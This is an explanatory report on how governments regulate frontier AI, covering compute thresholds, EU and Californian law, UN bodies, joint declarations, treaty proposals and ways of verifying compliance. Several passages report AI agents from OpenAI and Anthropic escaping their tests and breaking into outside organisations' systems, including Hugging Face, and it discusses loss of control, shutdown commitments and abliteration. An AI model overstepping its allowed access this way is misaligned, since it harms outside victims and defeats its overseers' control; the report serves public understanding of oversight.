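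Combining a compute threshold with tests of ability seems best. The threshold could be set low enough to catch almost every serious candidate, and the test results could then determine which models need strict controls. A harmless model caught by the threshold would only have to go through the tests. California's SB 53 already provides for its definitions to change. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them, taking account of international standards and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The legislature would still have to enact any changes.

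### AGI is missing from the laws

None of these rules uses "artificial general intelligence" as a legal category. The EU regulates "general-purpose AI models", California "frontier models" and China "generative AI services". If OpenAI announced that it had built AGI, the announcement alone would not change the company's duties under any of these rules.

The European and Californian definitions both include breadth. Under SB 53's definition, a model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. But neither definition depends on whether the model is as skilled as a person. The EU instead bases systemic risk on "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard therefore rises as those models improve, whether or not they have reached human level.

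This is mostly an advantage. Experts disagree about whether AGI already exists, so a law triggered by it would encourage companies to argue in court that their models lacked some human ability. A model also doesn't have to be general to be dangerous, since one that helped people make pathogens would be a threat even if it could not write a contract. However, the Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which gives "super intelligence" a much broader meaning than researchers give it.

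The laws have other gaps that matter more than their failure to name AGI. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A military project to build AGI could therefore fall outside both laws.

The rules also cover different risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds that American bills on frontier AI all cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes committed with little human control, and most add loss of control. The EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. China's list includes political speech that the US and EU would protect. Governments would find it easiest to reach an agreement on frontier models that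 covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

### The EU's first big test

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic (ΚΥΠΕ's *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026)). The investigations would concern the Hugging Face break-in and similar escapes from tests at Anthropic, whose agents attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, says that proceedings could open in December but might slip to January. Officially, the Commission has only asked both companies for information, including whether the agents had attacked any organisations in the EU, and is assessing their replies.

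Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers were already questioning whether the Act covers these events when the Commission's AI Office began its inquiries. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the company puts it on the market. Both sets of attacks happened during tests, so the companies can argue that they are exempt. They can also argue that lawmakers included the exemption so that developers would look for dangerous behaviour before release, and that punishing developers for what they find would discourage testing.

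People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The text partly supports this view, because it requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess and reduce possible risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use. That word would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also covers activity before a model goes on the market, so it would be hard to apply to tests on a model that customers were already using.

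The Commission's case therefore looks stronger for released models than for unreleased ones. The exemption's purpose doesn't fit either set of incidents well, because a test that stays inside a laboratory mainly puts the laboratory at risk, while these tests harmed outsiders. But if a court decides that the exemption's wording covers these tests anyway, the EU will have little power over models while their developers know least about them. SB 53 is clearer, since it expressly requires large developers to assess the risks of using their frontier models internally.

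### Three tools for bringing the rules together

Governments can reduce these differences without passing identical laws, for example by sharing technical standards, which are detailed instructions for tasks such as testing whether a model helps with hacking. Two countries can then set different penalties and still accept the same test report. Both Western laws allow for this. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use national and international standards, and companies that follow officially approved European standards will be presumed to comply with the AI Act. Until those standards exist, developers can rely on a code of practice published in July 2025.

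Standards work best where experts agree on what to measure, but there is no settled test for loss of control. The people who understand frontier models best tend to work for the companies that build them. ARI thinks their knowledge should inform the standards but that governments should make the final decision.

Mutual recognition goes further, because each regulator accepts work done by the other. The EU and the United States already do this for inspections of medicine factories, which saves both from inspecting the same plant, though each still decides which drugs to approve. SB 53 has a domestic version, which lets California designate a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to its own or stricter. A developer can then follow the federal rule instead, and if it breaks that rule, it also breaks California's law. The provision covers only federal rules on incident reporting, so following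 European law doesn't count, but lawmakers could write an international version in much the same way.

To recognise each other's safety tests, countries would need to agree on how to run them. Results can depend heavily on the harness, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores illustrate. A regulator that accepted a foreign test of a model's hacking ability without checking the harness could badly underestimate that ability. Developers also release new versions every few months, so regulators would need to agree on how long a result stays valid.

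A large market's rules can spread without an international agreement. A company that wants European customers may find it cheaper to follow EU rules everywhere than to run two sets of procedures. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. It should be strong for duties that apply during training, since a company usually trains a model once for the whole world. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice, but Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

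The effect is weaker at release, because a company can withhold a product from a market. Meta did this in 2024, when it kept its new multimodal Llama models out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The effect is weaker still between the United States and China, since the leading American chatbots are not officially available in China.

Harmonisation can also lower standards. The Great American AI Act would replace differing state laws with one national rule, which would make compliance easier but could leave people less protected than they are in California. ARI and Anthropic both say Congress should override state laws only if the federal rules are strong, and only on the matters those rules cover.

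## International statements, bodies and agreements so far

Apart from the EU's AI Act, which applies in 27 countries, no international agreement requires developers to test a frontier model before release. No agreement, including the Act, limits how capable a model may become. Since 2023, governments have produced a human rights treaty, some voluntary codes, two UN bodies and a series of joint statements. The statements have become more specific about frontier models, but the United States and China, where most of those models come from, did not sign the latest ones.

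### The treaty, the code and the summits

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. Non-members including the United States, Canada and Japan have signed. Signing creates few duties. A country must ratify the treaty to be bound by it, and the treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force.

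Countries that ratify the treaty must make sure that AI is compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each country can apply the treaty's rules or take its own measures. The treaty excludes national defence and most research and development. It could therefore matter a good deal to someone refused a benefit by a government's software, but it has little effect on a private company training a frontier model.

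The Hiroshima process addresses developers more directly. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for companies building advanced AI. Companies that follow it are expected to test models before release, publish known limitations and protect weights from theft. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published companies' answers to a common questionnaire about how they follow the code. This makes the companies easier to compare, though they are reporting on themselves.

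The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, made the most demanding promise of the series. Each company would decide for itself what level of risk was intolerable, publish that level, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below it.

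After Seoul, the summits focused less on catastrophic risk. In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The New Delhi summit in February 2026 gave more attention to access and economic development.

The summits also led to a network of national institutes that test AI models. Its founding members in 2024 were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, but not China. The institutes have run joint tests to see how differences in method affect the results. The institutes make no rules, but regulators will need this kind of work if they are to accept one another's test reports. The network dropped "safety" from its name in late 2025 and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

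### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly meeting where governments can discuss AI. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two can share a nationality. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI, but are not supposed to tell governments what to do. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

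The panel belongs to the UN and reports to all its members. It is separate from the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out of the Bletchley summit, though Yoshua Bengio leads both. He co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel published its *Preliminary Report* in time for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues write in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (2026) that the report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and the erosion of democratic institutions. Bengio put more stress on frontier models, saying in an interview in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) that science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would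 not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users.

The Dialogue was a forum for discussion, not a negotiation. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, used it to announce a child safety pledge, a network for building AI skills, a Global Fund for AI and a project on environmental transparency. These initiatives could be useful, but none of them addresses how companies build frontier models. Guterres is about to leave office, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push them.

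By September the mood had changed because OpenAI's agents had since broken into Hugging Face. The panel warned on 21 September that safeguards were "unravelling". The next day Guterres asked countries to work towards a shared framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He also called for "responsible pacing" of AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*).

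### A Call for Control

On the day of the panel's warning, the prime minister of Norway and the president of Finland released a joint statement, printed in full in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). At launch, it was signed by 22 leaders and ministers from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The statement stayed open for more signatures, and *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the count at 21 countries a day later.

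The signatories make requests of three groups:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
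- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

The leaders "call for" all this, which commits them to very little. They ask companies for mandatory testing, but only governments can make a test mandatory for every company, and the signatories don't promise to do so. The EU already requires testing for the models it considers riskiest, so its members have less left to do than Kenya or Singapore would.

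The institution is the most ambitious idea in the Call. It could bring governments together before a crisis, though it would not have the power to stop a training run. When Anthropic announced in November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, governments might well have wanted to discuss it with one another, but no one was responsible for convening them. However, the Call doesn't define its thresholds, and the problems of measuring abilities or training compute would apply to them too.

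Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as absent. France's absence was odd enough that Le Monde Informatique mentioned it in the headline of *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. France doesn't seem to have objected to the general idea, because two days later its foreign minister urged countries to write rules together at the UN and set up a global system to govern AI. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. But without the United States and China, the signatories have direct authority over few of the most important AI companies.

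### The Security Council briefing

France used its September presidency of the UN Security Council to arrange a meeting on AI and international security on the 23rd. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke, so the Council heard from both the company whose agents had carried out the July attack and its victim.

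By then the Hugging Face attack was one of several known incidents. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were also involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, which distributes software to programmers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models reached other organisations' systems during tests.

Altman said that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", quoted in BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common standards for measuring abilities and risks, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure about new weaknesses. He also said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence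 that they can align, monitor and secure them.

Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess what frontier models can do. A narrow ban is attractive because no government would openly oppose it. But most countries have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so the harder part would be stopping criminals and terrorists from using a model to develop them.

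Bengio also wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system, but he went further by calling for governments to license frontier AI. He rejected the companies' complaint that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could," he said. "They can." Each company does choose its own pace, but one that slows down alone may lose its lead. Licensing could solve that problem within a single country.

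The governments disagreed much more than the speakers did. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language account of the meeting. Britain's foreign secretary argued that people would get the full benefits of AI only if it was regulated. Russia's representative agreed that humans must control AI, but wanted each state to decide how and international talks to proceed by consensus among governments, which would let any one government block a decision.

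### The Paris declaration

On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 politicians, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. Unlike the September Call, the resulting declaration has companies among its signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). Four research and policy groups also supported the declaration.

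A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It listed only nine companies because the Japanese company Sakana AI was missing. Five of the nine governments had also signed the Call. The declaration included three of the rich countries that were absent in September, but 15 of the Call's 20 original countries, including Germany and every African signatory, were not on the list.

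| Subject | Call for Control (21 September) | Paris declaration (9 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Mandatory before release, with access for independent evaluators | Developers commit to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Standards | Governments should develop and coordinate them | Signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating models and managing risk |
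| Test results | Not covered | Signatories agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
| Incidents | Governments should share reports of serious ones | Signatories commit to reporting and early warning, but only "recognize the value" of stronger arrangements |
| Shutdown | Not covered | Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models they control |
| Damage | Not covered | Governments "recognize the need" for clear legal responsibility, including across borders |
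| Whistleblowers | Not covered | Governments commit to confidential channels and protection from retaliation |
| New institution | UN members should explore creating one | None, though signatories will explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" on incidents would help |

The Paris declaration's wording is stronger where the signatories have less to lose. They "agree" to publish non-sensitive results in a common format, which costs little, but governments only "recognize the need" for clear laws on paying for damage in another country, which could be very expensive. The developers' promise on shutdown is one of the firmest, and it usefully covers training and internal use as well as models on sale. They also acknowledge the danger of abliteration (editing a model's weights so that it stops refusing harmful requests), but they don't commit to any measure against it.

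Signatories also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This adds little in countries with demanding standards, which companies mostly have to obey anyway, and nothing in countries without standards. It could still matter where a government recognises standards without making them law.

The official versions differ on whether to include verification, which matters a great deal for any future treaty. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text, the participants agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification". The Canadian version omits verification, and nobody has said who would carry it out.

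Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk and is weaker here than the Seoul promises, which committed each company to stop at a limit of its own. It also lacks Google and Meta, which made the Seoul promises in 2024. It is better than Seoul on incident reporting and on comparing test results, for which companies need a common method.

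### Washington and Beijing

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he said. He added that the United States would watch the technology closely and try to keep its lead safely.

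The United States took a different view in 2024. That March it led the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which passed without a vote, and in September it signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty. There are respectable reasons for the change. American companies have the best models, so common limits would restrict them more than anyone else. A UN body would also give authoritarian governments a say in how those companies work, and a government that cheated could gain on one that complied. These are arguments against a particular kind of global authority, but they are much weaker against sharing incident reports, which would help American hospitals and banks as much as foreign ones.

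China's position sounds like the opposite. At the Security Council it called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked countries to give development and security equal weight. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the Chinese government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The proposal gives priority to cooperation and access, particularly for developing countries, and contains much less on limits on training powerful models.

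That emphasis suits China, whose companies publish the weights of many of their best models and want other countries to build on them. It also appeals to governments that worry more about being left behind than about loss of control. China supports global rules and signed the Bletchley declaration in 2023, but it has not backed this autumn's texts. A common method for evaluating models will be of limited use if Chinese laboratories don't take part.

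American and Chinese officials held their first meeting on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement has no inspections or penalties, and neither side presumably had to give up anything it wanted. Even so, it is a useful precedent for the sort of narrow agreement that Amodei proposed, and it didn't need a new international organisation.

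### Countries without frontier laboratories

Most governments consider the gap between countries with frontier laboratories and those without at least as pressing as the danger from the models. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian ambassador who co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue, told Global Issues that frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries". He said developing countries feared falling too far behind to ever catch up. His co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, pointed out that some countries are still struggling with internet connections.

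At the General Assembly, President Lula of Brazil accused a handful of companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" while bypassing the UN and its scientific panel. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, warned that AI would deepen inequality unless countries prepared for it. He plans a centre where international organisations, development banks and companies can work on uses such as health and food security. President Macron of France wants every region to have its own computing power and models, and the ability to audit the models it uses. France is better placed than most countries to build its own models because it has Mistral, but even a country that cannot train a frontier model could learn to test one.

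These governments want more access to powerful AI, which often means cheap models with public weights, but they also want protection from systems they had no part in building. These demands can conflict. The Call's signatories tried to meet both by asking for oversight "without widening the gap between countries" in access to the benefits, but they offered no money for it. The Paris signatories have promised to create a shared store of test methods and results. This would be a cheap way to help, because a ministry in Sierra Leone could then use evaluations it could not afford to carry out itself.

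### AGI, loss of control and what has changed

Like the national laws, these texts do not treat artificial general intelligence as a separate category. They refer instead to AI systems, advanced AI or frontier models. They differ more in how they deal with loss of control.

| Text | Legal force | Wording on control |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code (2023) | Voluntary | Mentions models that copy themselves or train other models |
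| Bletchley declaration (2023) | Political statement | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Binding once ratified and in force | Requires oversight, without naming loss of control |
| Call for Control (2026) | Political statement | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" |
| Paris declaration (2026) | Political statement | Names "loss of control" as a risk of autonomy or misalignment |

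The Paris wording is the plainest, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Having signed, either company would find it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction, though neither was likely to do so.

The international efforts have mostly made more information available to people outside the companies. Several governments have institutes that can test frontier models, many developers publish safety frameworks, and governments without their own experts can read the UN panel's assessments. Developers still decide whether to train or release a model, subject to any national laws that apply.

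The shutdown mechanisms promised in Paris would not have been enough in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI didn't know for about a week that its own agents were responsible. The promised alert system between companies, if it worked, could perhaps have saved some of that time. Better monitoring inside OpenAI would have helped more, but the developers only "recognize the importance" of such monitoring.

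On 12 November, Britain and Norway signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Cabinet Office. It says that Britain's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, should share methods for testing models and what they know about the risks. The ministers undertook to "explore" this work, and the statement creates no legal rights or obligations.

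## Proposals for a binding agreement and how compliance could be checked

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several agreements that would limit how capable an AI system may become, which no existing agreement does. They range from a UN convention, with most details still to be negotiated, to a draft treaty that would let its members attack a data centre as a last resort.

### What the main proposals would do

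The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly consists of the Assembly's former presidents, who can advise governments but can't bind them. In 2024 it called for a panel of experts on AGI. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) lists the members, who included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Lan Xue, with the futurist Jerome Glenn in the chair. dw2 (2025), in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, quotes the panel's four proposals for a special session of the Assembly:

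- an observatory to track progress towards AGI and warn governments early
- a system for certifying that an AGI is secure and trustworthy
- a framework convention with tiers of risk, ranging from shared standards and licences to joint research facilities, and "red lines or tripwires" for developers
- a study of whether the UN should have an AGI agency

In a framework convention, governments agree on aims and procedures first and leave the hard limits for later, which makes it easier to sign. But the panel didn't define its tiers or propose penalties, so governments can't yet tell what they would be accepting. In a May 2026 briefing, Glenn was still looking for member states to request the special session.

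*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), distinguishes what governments should prohibit, mainly runaway development towards superintelligence, from powerful general systems that they should manage. Aguirre takes AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence", and his proposed licences become stricter as a system combines more autonomy, generality and intelligence. The essay also proposes absolute caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations a second for running one, which is roughly what 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do at full speed. GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 operations, would fall just under the training cap.

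The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction, wants a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. People could keep using existing models, but research into better training methods and faster AI chips would mostly stop, possibly for decades.

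The United States and China would run this agreement through a council that other countries could join later. The council could make a violator accept extra monitoring or give up its chips, and could call for sanctions. If those measures failed, members could sabotage the violator's project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy them by military force. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

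A simpler proposal is to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for this in October 2025. The statement does not propose a compute limit, an inspectorate or penalties. Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, renewed the call in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), after the Hugging Face break-in.

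In 2023 Miotti, Jason Hausenloy and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a joint laboratory that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else. The three left open how to enforce the ban.

| Proposal | Main rule | Trigger | Enforcer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN expert panel | Licences, certification and red lines | Tiers of risk, not yet defined | Perhaps a new UN agency | Not specified |
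| *Keep the Future Human* | Licences, with absolute caps on compute | 10^27 operations in training, 10^20 a second in use | National regulators, under an agreement between governments | Legal liability, and chips that lose permission to run |
| MIRI's draft treaty | No large training runs, and limits on research | 10^24 operations, or a cluster above 16 H100s | A council led by the US and China | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
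| Superintelligence statement | No development of superintelligence | Not defined | Governments | Not specified |
| MAGIC | Advanced AI only in one shared laboratory | Advanced work outside it | Member states | Not specified |

### Inspectorates, a scientific panel and a shared laboratory

Most of these designs borrow from older institutions. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the chemical weapons inspectorate, point to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that governments have managed before, and they want the same for AI. Whether the older methods would work for AI depends on why they worked before.

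The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can track physical materials, since a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and producing either takes a large plant. Its statute also offers countries a bargain that pairs inspections with help on peaceful nuclear technology. The IAEA reported in 2025 that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force. AI chips are also scarce and hard to make, and Aguirre thinks they would be easier to control than uranium because manufacturers can build locks into them. But the compute needed for a given AI ability falls severalfold every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not, and AI models can be copied.

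The IAEA's record is mixed as well. India, Pakistan and Israel built bombs outside the non-proliferation treaty, and North Korea left the treaty and built one. Inspectors have been unable to verify North Korea's nuclear work for more than a decade, according to the UN's *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*. Four more nuclear states in half a century is fewer than many people once feared. But if MIRI is right that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, the same record for AI would be a disaster.

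In 2023, Guterres suggested the IAEA as a model for an AI agency. The following year, his advisory body decided not to recommend such an agency for the time being, according to ABC News' *UN experts urge United Nations to lay foundations for global governance*.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have declared 97 production plants, and inspectors have confirmed the destruction of most of them. The convention handles dual use well because it lets factories make many of the same chemicals for medicines or pesticides if they accept inspection. AI has the same dual-use problem in an extreme form. Most armies could give up chemical weapons without losing much, but no large country thinks that about AI. Even this ban has failed at times. Syria's forces used chemical weapons again after the country joined in 2013.

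Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, so they can't easily disown the findings later. The UN's scientific panel on AI instead draws its authority from members who serve "independent of any government, company, or institution". It produced a first assessment within months of its appointment, while the climate panel takes years over each of its main reports. But climate scientists can measure the atmosphere themselves, whereas much of the best evidence about frontier models belongs to the companies. Agreement is also no easier to reach on the AI panel. Glenn's briefing quotes Bengio as saying that the panel had no working group on AGI, and that both industry-affiliated members and ordinary academics had resisted discussing more hypothetical risks such as loss of control.

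Twelve European countries founded CERN, a physics laboratory, in 1954 to share the cost of accelerators that none wanted to pay for alone. Sharing was easy because the results had no direct military or commercial value, and everyone could read them. Frontier AI is also expensive, but several companies can already afford it, and the finished model would be valuable enough to steal. A shared AI laboratory would end the race only if everyone else stopped, so it would need the same inspections as a compute cap. CERN is a better precedent for joint safety research, where countries lose little by publishing.

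### Counting chips

Inspectors would start by finding out how many AI chips exist and who has them. This is realistic because only a few companies control the main steps in making the chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns on them. Two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a declared data centre.

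China's own supply chain is the main exception, and it is still small. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. But the memory shortage limiting Huawei should ease soon. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. If governments wait, more chips will come from factories that foreign inspectors have never visited.

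Counting new chips is already possible if manufacturers cooperate, but finding those already sold is harder. For example, Scher and colleagues can estimate only that smugglers had probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by late 2025. Sales records also don't show what buyers do with the chips or who rents them over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the United States needs a rule requiring sellers to identify their customers, as banks must, or something similar.

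An agreement would also need a common unit of computing power. Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many operations each can do per second. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI compare 8-bit operations, while MIRI's draft uses 16-bit operations. A chip that is unusually fast at one of these could fall above or below a treaty limit depending on the definition.

### Finding data centres from outside

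Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity and give off so much heat. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn without permission. The study, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), had four steps.

1. They bought satellite images and counted the cooling units on the roofs. One group of buildings had too few to house powerful AI chips, so they left it out.
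2. From the type, size and number of units on the other four buildings, they estimated how much heat the equipment could remove, and so how much power the computers could use. The answer was 286 megawatts.
3. They looked for signs of activity. Water vapour over a cooling tower and coloured blurs around the fans, which meant that the blades were turning, suggested that three of the buildings were running.
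4. They used estimates of Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay before installation, to work out which chips were inside. They arrived at about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

A 910C does about 0.76 times the work of an H100, so the site has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000, a nearly fourfold range. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. Horinger was an easy case because Huawei had published information about it, and Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists company disclosures among its evidence.

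A fourfold range may be good enough for inspectors. The table uses the training speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, extended to Aguirre's higher cap.

| H100-equivalents at a site | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations | Usefulness of satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months | High |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years | High |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years | Limited |
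| 100 | 4 months | 320 years | None |
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years | None |

At these speeds, Horinger could exceed MIRI's limit in three or four hours, and in less than eight even with only 36,000 H100-equivalents. Its exact computing capacity therefore matters less than knowing that the site exists and inspecting it.

The table also shows the biggest practical weakness of MIRI's draft. A site with 1,000 chips could break the limit in under two weeks, and satellites might well miss it. Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informers and police work in the country concerned. Aguirre's cap is much easier to check, because breaking it in a reasonable time takes tens of thousands of chips. However, it allows models as powerful as Astra.

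### Inspecting sites

Inspections of declared sites could begin as soon as governments agreed to them. The IAEA already monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Inside a data centre, inspectors could compare serial numbers with sales records and seal the equipment.

Undeclared sites are a harder problem, for political reasons. MIRI's draft would give a country 24 hours to admit inspectors to a suspected site, up to 20 times a year. But the governing council, whose founding members are the United States and China, would have to approve each visit by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stronger rule on paper, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council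 vote to stop it, but no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Under MIRI's draft, the two powers would have to rely on spying on each other, which the draft protects by forbidding members to interfere with satellites and other remote surveillance. It would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

Checking what a declared data centre's chips are used for is the least developed part of verification. Even on site, an inspector can't tell whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model, and the owner won't want to reveal its code, its customers' data or military secrets.

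Inspectors can already use some crude methods, such as switching chips off and sealing them, measuring power use and network traffic, or fitting slow cables between the chips. Slow cables hinder ordinary training but still allow a finished model to run, because training requires chips to exchange far more data. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of the training producing attempts, which looks the same from outside.

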